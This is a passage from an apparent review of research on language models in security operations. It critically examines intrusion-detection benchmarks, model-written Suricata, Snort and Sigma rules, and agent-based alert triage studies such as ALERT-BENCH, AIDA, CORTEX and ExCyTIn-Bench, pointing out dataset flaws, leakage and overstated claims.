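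They report a recall of 85.0% for the traditional detectors, 91.2% for GPT-2 and 96.8% for the combination. The combination should have higher recall, because each detector can catch attacks that the others miss. They also report fewer false alarms, which is hard to explain because a system that flags whatever any of its parts flags also raises every part's false alarms. The published scores imply about 11 false alarms for every 100 attacks from the traditional detectors and only 2.5 from the combination. That would be possible if the parts ran at stricter settings inside the combination, but the researchers do not describe such a change.

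The timings raise a similar problem. GPT-2 took 18.7 milliseconds per event, while the combined system that includes it took 9.3. This could happen if the system skipped GPT-2 for most events, but the published rule uses all three detectors. The researchers also describe the training inconsistently. They say they used GPT-2 without fine-tuning, but list a learning rate and up to ten rounds of training.

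The study includes no comparison with a decision tree, so it cannot show whether GPT-2 was worth adding. A random forest might have raised recall as much with far less computation. Combining detectors is a reasonable idea, but these results are weak evidence for it.

### Why high scores do not carry over to live networks

Language models often score 98% or 99% on public datasets, but so do methods that need less compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks on CIC-IDS2017, and all four caught at least 99.9% of attacks of familiar types. Zaro calls these figures an upper limit on performance in the field, not an estimate of it, and the reasons apply to most of the tests above.

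Engelen and colleagues audited CIC-IDS2017, one of the most used datasets in the field. They found systematic errors in how its makers had assembled and labelled the flows, and released corrected data. Zaro recounts that Liu and colleagues then measured how common such errors were across datasets, and that Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially change detectors' scores. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) traces some of the faults to CICFlowMeter, the program that converted the packets into flows, which duplicated or miscalculated some measurements and recorded wrong protocols. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), users of CIC-IDS2017 and its successor CSE-CIC-IDS2018 have also reported duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and outdated attack tools.

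Datasets can still have problems after their labels are corrected. Zaro started from an improved release with about 2.1 million usable flows and still had to discard 18% of them because they were exact duplicates or identical records with different labels. If duplicates stay in, a random split can put the same flow in both the training and the test data, and the detector can then classify it from memory. After cleaning, only 104 of more than 280,000 attack flows came from attacks on web applications, so a detector could miss all of them without any visible effect on its overall score.

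Different papers also use different versions of the data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the mix of traffic in published tests on CIC-IDS2017 and found no two alike. Some researchers had merged classes and others had left some out, so one paper may report a higher score than another only because its version of the data was easier to classify.

**Artificial traffic.** The CIC-IDS2017 dataset contains 40 hours of traffic recorded over five days in July 2017. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) lists the dataset's harmless traffic as synthetic. Traffic that follows a programmed model of user behaviour is likely to be more regular than traffic from a real organisation, where staff install unusual software and misconfigure devices. The harmless traffic in CIC IoT 2023 is more realistic because it comes from real devices, but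 one laboratory's devices cannot represent every network.

Detectors in real use have to cope with months of change, and they can do worse on later traffic even within a single recording. Zaro's main test mixed flows from the whole period, so closely related flows from one attack could appear in both the training and test data. In a second test, Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the rest. The share of harmless flows that they wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to about 1.5%, and one neural network's recall fell from 99.9% to 96.2%.

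A detector can score well by learning patterns that come from how the test traffic was recorded. In a laboratory, the attacks may come from the same few machines at set times, so a model can use addresses or timestamps to identify them. Mehavilla and colleagues list nine earlier studies of language models as detectors, and at least six gave the models addresses, ports or timestamps. One of these reported near-perfect detection with a model that received destination ports. The model in Al-Hammouri's study also received addresses and timestamps.

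Deleting those fields helps but does not remove every shortcut. In the files that Mehavilla and colleagues used, all Mirai traffic used UDP, and 99.8% of its connections received no reply. The field that records whether a connection ran inside a tunnel also had a large influence on XGBoost, which associated it with Mirai. Companies often tunnel ordinary traffic, for example when employees work from home, so the same clue could mislead a detector on an office network.

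Attacks make up an unrealistically large share of the test data. They account for about one in six flows in Zaro's cleaned data, about half of Rehman and colleagues' samples, and about 98% of flows in the CIC IoT 2023 files that Mehavilla and colleagues chose, before they balanced the classes. As the base-rate calculation implies, such proportions inflate precision and F1 scores, including the 0.99 that Zaro's detectors reached while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless flows.

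CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 have been public for years, so a recent language model may have read parts of them, including the labels, during training. None of the studies above tested for this. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are older than CIC IoT 2023, so prior exposure cannot explain their results on that dataset. The prompted Qwen models did badly, so exposure does not seem to have helped them much either. It would matter most if a new general-purpose model scored very well on an old dataset.

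### Attacks of unseen types

The usual argument for replacing signatures with a language model is that the model can recognise attacks nobody has described. An ordinary test cannot show this, because the training and test data contain the same types of attack. Researchers have to leave a whole type out of the training data and then check whether the detector catches it.

Sudasinghe and colleagues appear to have done something similar. They left ten attack types out of the fine-tuning and report 42.6% accuracy on them, which they describe as "practical zero-shot capability". But they also gave the system a searchable store with 700 examples of each of those types. For every test flow, the system looked up the three most similar examples and showed them to the model. Adding a new attack without retraining is useful, but somebody still has to collect and label examples first, much as somebody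 has to write a signature. Al-Hammouri and colleagues held out no attack types, although they claim in their title to detect "zero-day threats" (attacks that defenders do not yet know).

Zaro ran a proper test with conventional detectors. Each was set to flag about 1% of harmless flows and was retrained six times, each time without one family of attacks, such as password guessing or port scans. These are the average results:

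| Detector | Familiar attacks caught | Held-out families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Small transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

The four detectors performed almost equally well on familiar attacks but very differently on new ones, so a test using only familiar attacks would have given no reason to prefer the random forest. The transformer, which uses the same basic architecture as a language model, did worst. But it was small and trained only on flow records, so its result does not show how a model trained on a wide range of text would perform. Held-out tests sometimes produce better results. Sarhan and colleagues, whose work Zaro cites, found that detectors caught most unseen classes but failed on certain groups that differed markedly from the attacks in training.

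The closest equivalent for language models among these studies comes from Bui and colleagues. The mix of attacks in their firewall data changed sharply in mid-August 2023. When they trained BERT only on events up to 15 August, it scored 0.73 on later events, compared with 0.92 when the training data ran to 21 August. The best conventional method fell from 0.88 to 0.68. BERT kept its lead of four or five points, but the new attacks lowered its score almost as much. Six more days of training data made a far larger difference than the choice between a language model and a conventional one.

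## Tests of models that read threat reports and write rules

A language model can draft rules for an ordinary detection engine, as Google's rule-writing agent does. It then runs once per rule instead of once per event, so its speed and price hardly matter. The model often starts from a threat report, in which a security company or government agency describes an attack it has investigated.

### From a threat report to a rule

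A threat report usually contains indicators, which are specific traces such as a file name or web domain the attackers used, and techniques, which are the attackers' methods, such as scheduling a program to run later. MITRE's catalogue numbers each technique. A rule based on a technique lasts longer than one based on a domain, which stops working when the attackers change the domain, but it is less precise and more likely to match something harmless.

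*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, tests models on the whole process, from reading threat reports to writing detection rules. In one task, an agent has to detect attackers who schedule commands on a Linux machine. It looks for a relevant report, finds the technique in MITRE's catalogue and identifies the log that shows which programs start. It then writes a search for the scheduling program and the suspicious form of command, runs it on recorded logs and revises it. Finally, it submits the search and a rule in Sigma, a common format that can be translated for different SIEMs.

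A draft rule should pass these checks before deployment. Loading it into the detection engine exposes syntax errors. Replaying a recording of the attack shows whether the rule fires, and replaying harmless activity shows how often it fires by mistake. An expert then judges whether the rule would work outside these recordings.

A written rule keeps the engine's speed and repeatability, and it is easier to test than a model's verdict. In one case from *Trident* (2026), a language model classified a program as malware because of one suspicious behaviour. The researchers had Gemini write a rule to detect that behaviour and ran it on 7,006 harmless programs. The rule flagged 158 of them (2.3%), so the behaviour alone was weak evidence of malware.

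Like people who write signatures, these models can't write a rule for an attack until someone has described it. *RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives the example of React2Shell, a severe flaw in widely used web software. Researchers disclosed it on 3 December 2025, when nobody had reported any attacks. Within five days, intruders were active on vulnerable machines. A model that drafts a rule within an hour of disclosure could help a great deal in such a case, but not against an attacker who exploited the flaw before disclosure.

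### How accurately models read threat intelligence

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, includes 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports. Each question has up to six options, and a model must choose all the right ones and no others. Models given the reports as page images answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. They scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher with the extracted text.

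One wrong option spoils an otherwise correct answer, so the models may have understood more of what they read than these scores suggest. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind those of late 2026. One question depended on a screenshot of QR codes. All six models answered it correctly from the image alone, but three got it wrong when they also received the text.

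*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested how often models invent or miss indicators, which a multiple-choice test cannot show. Three models listed indicators from sandbox reports, which record what a suspicious program does when it runs in isolation. The models found 363 to 461 of the 1,472 labelled indicators, a recall of 25% to 31%. The paper also tested two sets of fixed extraction rules. The permissive set listed 15,019 items that were not indicators, and the strict set listed 2,115. For files, the models' precision averaged 80%, compared with 7% and 40% for the fixed rules.

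The published figures imply that the models had much better precision than both sets of fixed rules but much lower recall, since the fixed rules found nearly every labelled indicator. The low recall may matter less for rule writing than it seems, because many of the indicators were almost identical file paths produced by one behaviour, and a single rule might cover them all. A bigger problem is that the models also named techniques for which the reports contained no evidence.

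*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), which tests extraction from malicious scripts, sorts such errors by type. Smaller models often repeated an example from their instructions. The strongest models made fewer obvious mistakes, but they returned near-copies of real indicators or gave indicators at the wrong level of detail. A rule containing a near-copy is dangerous because it looks right and loads normally but may never fire.

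Naming the wrong attacker would do less damage, since an engine matches traffic regardless of who sent it. The wrong name could still mislead an analyst who reads the alert. CyberSOCEval asks models to identify attackers that a report does not name, but its overall score combines these questions with the others.

### How much the reports help

To build their benchmark, Chakraborty and colleagues recreated attacks on isolated systems, working from 37 public reports and references, and recorded the logs. They tested 16 model configurations on 50 tasks. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 65% based on the finished rule and search and 35% on intermediate steps.

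Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.637. The models averaged 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but 0.282 for attacks on cloud accounts and services, where an agent had to connect events from several logs.

These scores are shares of the available points, not detection rates. Opus 4.6 earned about 57% of the points for the finished detection, and another language model awarded some of those points. The agents also developed their searches on the same logs used to score them, so the results do not show how the rules would perform on new data.

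The researchers then removed the tools for finding threat reports. Scores for the five models they tested fell by 0.08 to 0.15, and the researchers concluded that the reports were essential for good detections. Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion, because most of the drop came from points for finding a relevant report, which no model could earn without the tools. The quality of the finished detections, scored separately from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. The reports probably added little because the task instructions already described the behaviour to look for.

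### What the automatic checks catch

Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu measured the effect of each check separately. Their system, RuleAutoPilot, starts from network traffic recorded while malware runs, so it does not need a written report. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote Suricata rules for 1,296 recordings. The researchers compared the connections these rules flagged with those flagged in the same recordings by Emerging Threats Open, a free set of expert-written rules. When a rule failed a check, the system tried to repair it up to three times.

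| Checks applied | Agreement with expert rules (F1) | Harmless recordings with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Syntax | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Syntax and attack replay | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Syntax, attack replay and harmless replay | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Replaying the attack improved agreement most, and replaying harmless traffic removed most of the false alarms. The final false-alarm rate of 0.006% must be an average over the separate sets of rules that the system wrote for each malware recording, because the researchers had fewer than 1,000 harmless recordings for this test. If an organisation ran all 1,296 sets together, up to about 8% of harmless recordings could raise an alert.

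On a sample of 200 recordings, replacing gpt-oss-120b with the stronger Claude Opus 5 raised the F1 score from 0.524 to 0.656. A simple program that wrote a rule for every possible indicator scored 0.195. It had the highest recall, 81%, but its precision was 13%, and it wrote 31 rules per recording. The models were useful mainly because they selected which traces were worth writing a rule for.

The F1 score of 0.656 measures how closely the model's rules agreed with the expert rules about which traffic to flag, not the share of attacks they caught. A model therefore lost points for flagging malicious traffic that the expert rules had missed. Every malware recording also triggered at least one expert rule, so the test cannot show whether a model would fill gaps in an existing rule set, which is the main reason to use a model.

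The model-written rules did carry over to other samples of the same malware family, where they flagged 57% of the relevant connections, compared with 60% for the expert rules. On other families, they flagged only 3%, compared with 9% for the expert rules.

*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes a structured specification of the attack and conventional software compiles it into a rule. The rules detected 81.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms on harmless traffic from internet-connected devices. But the researchers tested detection on the same attack recordings the system had used to make the rules, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would detect new variants.

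### GenTI

*GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) describes a model trained specifically to write rules. The researchers collected about 150,000 network rules from sources such as Snort and Suricata, and 50,000 rules for YARA, a tool that matches patterns in files. They added threat intelligence to each rule and used 80% of the rules for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model, a fine-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-7B, receives an analyst's description of a threat and samples of the malicious content. It drafts a rule, revises it after tests on attack and harmless traffic, and then checks its syntax and logic and whether it raises false alarms.

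| Measure | GenTI | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that load | 89.5% | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| Fields that match the expert rule | 87.2% | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Overlap in MITRE techniques | 94.8% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Security effectiveness | 85.9% | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| Overall score | 89.4% | 80.4% | 73.5% |

Training on rules helped, since GenTI scored 16 points more than the model it was built from. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because the test rules came from the same collections as GenTI's training rules, which gave GenTI an advantage in matching how the rule writers fill in the fields. Language models had also supplied some of the threat intelligence in the dataset. "Security effectiveness" averages the detection rate and the share of harmless traffic that raises no alert, so a rule that never fired would score 50%.

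Detection of "unseen attacks" rose from about 45% with the untrained model to 87.4% with GenTI, while the false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 2.3%. The paper also gives GenTI's detection rate as 88.4%. "Unseen" here means absent from the training rules. GenTI still needs a description and samples of an attack, so the result does not show that it can detect attacks nobody has noticed.

Hadi and colleagues call the false-positive rate operationally acceptable but do not say whether they measured it per packet, per connection or by some other unit. If it is per event, a site with a million harmless events a day would get 23,000 false alarms a day, too many for any team to review.

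### Expert review

Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, asked people who work with detection rules to judge a model's drafts. The researchers had 27 open models write Snort rules from a description of a network and its machines' known vulnerabilities, sometimes with published exploit code. Including automatic corrections, about 65% of the 2,871 drafts loaded successfully, and the best large models reached 85% to 87% on one network. Only 22% of the rules from Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best models, were valid at the first attempt.

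Ten experts each judged four rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B. Only 37.5% of the judgements were positive, and in more than 70% of cases the experts said they would not deploy the rule unchanged. They most often complained that rules were too general and would fire on normal traffic. They also found clear mistakes, including a rule that matched a file-sharing protocol although its alert message described password guessing against a remote-login service.

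According to the abstract, experts found "logic hallucinations in 12% of cases", but the figure apparently comes from an automatic count of rules that contained an address from outside the network or referred to an unrelated vulnerability. The share was 2.8% without exploit code and 12.9% with it, partly because models copied example addresses from the code. The researchers removed these rules before the experts' review, so the mistakes that the experts found were additional.

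The study has no human-written rules for comparison, so it cannot show whether the experts would have rated a colleague's first draft more highly. Only four of the ten experts had at least three years' experience with detection engines. Those four were harsher than the other six, rejecting 11 of the 16 rules they judged.

### Comparison with human-written rules

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's rules with rules in daily use. The researchers work for Sublime Security, an email-security company, and tested its rule-writing agent. They hid one human-written rule at a time from the agent, showed it a single malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked for a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 real emails the company had received for analysis over 14 days.

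Adding up the results for the 11 published pairs of rules gives these totals, in which an email counts once for each rule that flagged it:

| | Malicious emails flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written rules | 3,345 | 66 | 98.1% |
| Agent-written rules | 740 | 16 | 97.9% |

The agent's rules flagged fewer harmless emails than the human rules did, but only because they flagged fewer emails overall. Their precision was about the same, and they caught 22% as many malicious emails. Results varied widely between rules. The agent's rule for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency company Coinbase caught 116 malicious emails, compared with 33 for the human rule, but it also produced all 16 of the agent's false alarms.

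Bertiger and colleagues scored each rule on its precision and on the share of its flagged emails that were malicious and that no other rule had caught. This scoring can favour a rule that catches very little. For fake voicemail notifications, the agent's rule caught 6 malicious emails and scored 0.917, while the human rule caught 304 and scored 0.826.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the competing rules had seen many examples of each attack. The test emails had been sent in for analysis and probably included far more attacks than an ordinary inbox, so both sets of rules could have lower precision in normal use. Each agent-written rule cost between $1.51 and $5.13, so a company could afford a narrow rule for every new attack it sees, but it would then have many more rules to review and maintain.

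## Tests of alert investigation on replayed attacks

Every detection rule, whether a person or a model wrote it, produces alerts that someone has to investigate. To test language models on this job, researchers replay a recorded attack through ordinary detection software and give a model the resulting alerts. They then compare its verdicts with a record of what the attacker did. The two most important results are how many real attacks the model wrongly dismisses and how many harmless alerts it leaves for people to review.

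### How ALERT-BENCH works

The most detailed of these tests is ALERT-BENCH, by Tsegai and colleagues, which replays a public four-day recording of an attack through the Wazuh SIEM. The attacker searched a web server for unlisted directories, looked for weaknesses in the website software WordPress, scanned for other network services, and gained administrator rights on a machine. The researchers chose this recording from a set of eight because it produced the fewest alerts, which made repeated runs affordable.

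The attack caused 225 of the 1,247 alerts in the sample. Of these, 220 came from the two web scans, three from the service scan and two from the attempt to gain administrator rights. Most of the 1,022 harmless alerts were about successful logins to a mail server, generic network events or the start of encrypted connections.

To investigate an alert, an agent could look up other alerts by rule, machine or time, search for a user or an address, count events, look for unusual patterns and check which machine was which. It then had to escalate or close the alert and give its reasons.

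### Five ways to organise the same model

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, made all the decisions. The researchers varied how the agent around it worked, using five common designs:

| Design | How the agent works | Attack alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches in one pass, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it | 51.1% |
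| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its decision, then revises it | 70.2% |

(The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other counts that the researchers published.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best and cost the least. It used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and vendors charge for) per alert, compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Its F1 score of 0.744 implies that it escalated only one harmless alert but closed 91 real ones, which is a bad balance for triage.

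The five designs missed different alerts. Only 32 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by all five designs, but 199 were escalated by at least one. A team that ran all five and reviewed every alert that any of them escalated would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also have had 143 false alarms and paid for five investigations per alert.

These are percentages of alerts, not attacks. All 225 alerts came from one campaign, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so an analyst would have had many chances to notice the intruder. A 40% miss rate would be much more dangerous for an attack that raised only one or two alerts.

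### Why the agents closed real attacks

The researchers recorded every search and its result, and found three recurring problems.

The agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. An empty result can be useful evidence, but it can also mean that the agent searched the wrong period or that the alert is the only trace of a scan. None of the designs checked for either possibility.

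The agents' habit of closing alerts when a search finds no records is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, the agents closed 1,148 alerts this way, and 937 of those decisions were right. The other 211 alerts were attacks. They make up about a third of the 602 attacks the agents missed, so empty searches cannot explain most of the misses. Some of these alerts may have been harder to judge anyway, so better searches would not necessarily have caught all 211.

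The second problem was that self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine reversed 95 decisions, changing 16 from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 right ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly escalated alerts it had rightly closed, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification closed many alerts it had rightly escalated, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent found no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones.

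Third, the agents took no extra care before closing an alert, though closing should require a more thorough investigation than escalating because nobody may look at the alert again. They made about the same number of searches before either decision. Four of the five designs had fewer successful searches before closing, with ReAct averaging 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating. This overlaps with the first problem, since an agent that closes alerts after finding nothing will have fewer successful searches before closing them.

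### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to fix these problems. It divides the work between three roles, all played by the same model:

1. An investigator makes up to five searches and commits to a verdict, citing the records that support it.
2. A challenger sees the verdict and the records, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
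3. A judge weighs both sides, then either decides or orders another round of searches, up to a maximum of three rounds.

The judge may close an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it, and a search that finds nothing is not enough.

In one case, the investigator found seven successful logins to a mailbox within three minutes and called them an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The challenger replied that all seven came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The judge closed the alert, which was a false alarm.

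On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA wrongly closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts to analysts (18.4% of the total), of which 218 were attacks and 12 were harmless. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

The improvement is large, but the challenger and judge do not explain the fall in missed attacks. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times in the full test, and every time it closed a harmless alert that the investigator had wanted to escalate. It never rescued an attack alert. The researchers' test of separate roles, on a subset of 300 alerts, points the same way:

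| Roles used | Attack alerts caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 harmless alerts | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone caught as many attack alerts as the full system. Adding the other two roles removed four false alarms but used more than five times as many tokens. The subset is small, and the difference in F1 score between the investigator alone and the full system could be due to chance.

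The investigator's instructions are the most likely reason for its success. They instruct the model to treat a missed attack as much worse than an unnecessary escalation, to try other searches when the first ones find nothing, and to consider that the alert text may be the only evidence of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues gave the five earlier designs the same tools and tool descriptions, but do not report giving them this advice. A fairer test of the three roles would add the same advice to Direct-Prompt and measure how much of the gap remained.

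The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. They then ran the system unchanged on a second recording from the same collection, in which the attacker went on to run commands remotely and steal data. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. This is good evidence that the instructions work beyond the first attack, although the researchers did not run the five simpler designs there for comparison.

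The choice of model also made a large difference. With the same three roles, the open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the subset of 300 alerts. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but raised 31 false alarms, and Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of them. GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, so its 40.4% miss rate is not an estimate of a current model's miss rate.

### A comparison with two existing rules

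The two web-server rules that raised almost all the attack alerts raised no harmless ones in the sample, according to the published counts of alerts by rule. Tsegai and colleagues do not make this comparison. One rule fires when a server rejects a request, for example because the page does not exist, and raised 187 alerts. The other fires when the same source causes several such errors, and raised 33.

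Suppose a SOC had escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else. Simple addition gives this result:

| Method | Attack alerts caught, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 |
| Escalating the two web-server rules | 220 | 0 |

The fixed policy would have beaten every agent at almost no cost, but nobody could have known in advance that these two rules would fire only on the attack. On a public website, they would also fire when visitors mistyped an address or followed a broken link, and a SOC that escalated every such alert would soon be overwhelmed.

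The comparison therefore counts against the test data more than it supports the two rules. The hard part of triage is telling an attack from harmless activity when both trigger the same rule. This sample hardly tests that, because it contains no harmless alerts from these two rules. Outside the web scans, there were only five attack alerts, and AIDA caught one of them. Tsegai and colleagues rightly say that five is too few for a conclusion. Some errors may also have been unavoidable, since three of AIDA's seven missed alerts came from log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

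The sample also has an unusually high share of real attacks, at 18% of alerts. At the Illinois SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, about 1 in 13,000 alerts was a real attack. AIDA escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts, so at the Illinois rate it would produce about 160 false escalations for every correct one.

### More evidence or a better procedure?

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a smaller Norwegian study, compared models that decide immediately with models that search the logs first. It used two half-hour periods from an earlier recording in the same series, one without an attack and one in which an attacker probed a web server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. The researchers invented a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and asked four models to classify it as malicious, benign or uncertain.

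In the simple version, a model received the alert and a short summary of the network logs, which gave the number of events and the most frequent signatures and addresses. In the longer version, the model chose searches from a prepared list. It could also add one search of its own and a keyword search of the login and system logs. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third returned either a verdict or a request for one more round. The researchers ran each version 100 times for each model and period.

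| Model | Attack called benign, summary only | Attack called malicious, with searches | Quiet period called benign, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 81% | 52% |

No model called the attack malicious from the summary alone. Eilertsen and colleagues write that all the models misclassified it as benign, but their table shows that about two thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain". An uncertain alert would normally go to an analyst, so GPT-5-mini, which answered "uncertain" every time, would have missed nothing but saved no work. With the searches, it recognised the attack in every run but still called every quiet period uncertain, so it would not have closed any false alarms.

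Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the difference between useless and accurate answers in this study almost entirely to the structure around the model, and describes the two versions as having the same data. But the searches gave the models much more data, including 286 failed logins to one account, which the summary did not mention. The failed-login rule described earlier would also have caught those. To measure the effect of the procedure alone, the researchers would have to give the same log entries to a model that decides in one step.

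A hundred runs on the same half hour also measure a model's consistency rather than how many different attacks it can catch. The instructions listed repeated login failures among the behaviours to look for, which made this attack easier to find. Eilertsen and colleagues reasonably present their system as a proof of concept and call for tests with real alerts and more kinds of attack.

### Conventional classifiers and written policies

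Language models also need to be compared with cheaper software that can sort alerts. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using 178 alerts they had labelled by hand. Eight general-purpose models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the research institute Ai2 classified each alert as true or false and gave it a priority from low to critical. The researchers also trained three conventional classifiers to separate true alerts from false ones.

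Several language models had high recall, but the best F1 score came from a linear support vector machine, a decades-old method that scores each alert by a weighted sum of its features. Unlike a language model, it must first be trained on labelled alerts. The test used only 178 alerts, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a SOC with a good archive of past decisions should try a simple classifier before paying for a language model.

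The models did much worse at prioritizing alerts. Some found most of the serious alerts but also gave high priority to many that did not deserve it. This is a considerable weakness for a team with more alerts than it can review.

CORTEX, the team of agents by Wei and colleagues, has the advantage of real data. The researchers collected several thousand investigations from working SOCs, including the analysts' steps and final decisions. One agent chooses a procedure for the alert, others gather evidence, and another decides whether the alert needs action. Wei and colleagues compared this team with two single agents:

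| System | F1 on alerts that needed action | Reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent without tools | 0.61 | 29.8% |
| Single agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% |

CORTEX did clearly better, but the published results do not show how many attacks it missed. Wei and colleagues list recall as one of their measures but give no figure for it. Their definition of the false-positive rate is also unclear. They say they calculated it on alerts that a system wrongly predicted to need no action, which, taken literally, describes missed attacks rather than false alarms.

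The instructions in the paper's appendix also make it hard to attribute the improvement to the language model. Under several procedures, the model compares a risk score or a count with a fixed threshold and escalates the alert if the number is higher. Under another, it escalates every alert from a particular vendor. An ordinary program could apply these policies faster and without mistakes. In one example, someone invites an outside guest into a company's finance group, and CORTEX closes the alert because the guest is not an administrator, although a human analyst might want to know why an outsider needed access.

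Wei and colleagues say they gave the single agents instructions and examples for each procedure, but they don't say whether these included the same thresholds. If they did not, part of CORTEX's lead comes from being given the SOC's policies. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, which sells security software, so an independent test would be especially useful.

### Following an attack through the logs

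Triage ends in a yes or no, but an investigator also has to work out which accounts, machines and files an attack involved. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this second skill. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company that Microsoft uses for product demonstrations, and stored the company's logs in a database of 57 tables.

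The questions are based on a graph that connects each alert to the accounts, addresses and files it mentions. A language model used the graph to write questions that give the agent one alert and require it to find something connected to another. For example, the agent might receive an alert about a suspicious login and have to find the identifier of an account that the attacker used later. It has to work out how the tables are organised and write its own database queries, with up to 25 steps per question. The test set contains 589 questions.

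A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer still earns 0.4 if it contains the finding from the step just before the solution, and less for earlier findings. In the original version of the benchmark, the best average score was 0.368. Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5 in October of that year, and the latest version of the paper gives these results:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |
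| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |

Because of the partial credit, a score of 0.606 means Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. The rise from 0.368 is still rapid progress, and the two leading models are about a year old. Much of the difficulty lies in using the database. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully had a correlation of 0.86 with the score, so some of the gains may come from better programming skills alone.

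One experiment in the paper addresses whether agents can work without conventional detectors. The database includes alerts from rules and other detectors. When the researchers removed these alerts and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alerts, it rose to 0.459. These runs allowed fewer steps than the main test. Wu and colleagues conclude that the alerts are crucial for investigation. This is plausible, but the experiment exaggerates the effect because the researchers had built the questions from the same alerts, so removing them took away the most direct route to the answers. A fairer test would draw its questions from the attacker's own record.

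### Small tests and broader criticism

Some published claims are supported by much less evidence. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) report a test in which a triage agent and fixed rules both had perfect precision, but the agent had perfect recall and the rules had a recall of 0.75. They conclude that triage by language models "can reduce missed detections and improve efficiency without sacrificing precision".

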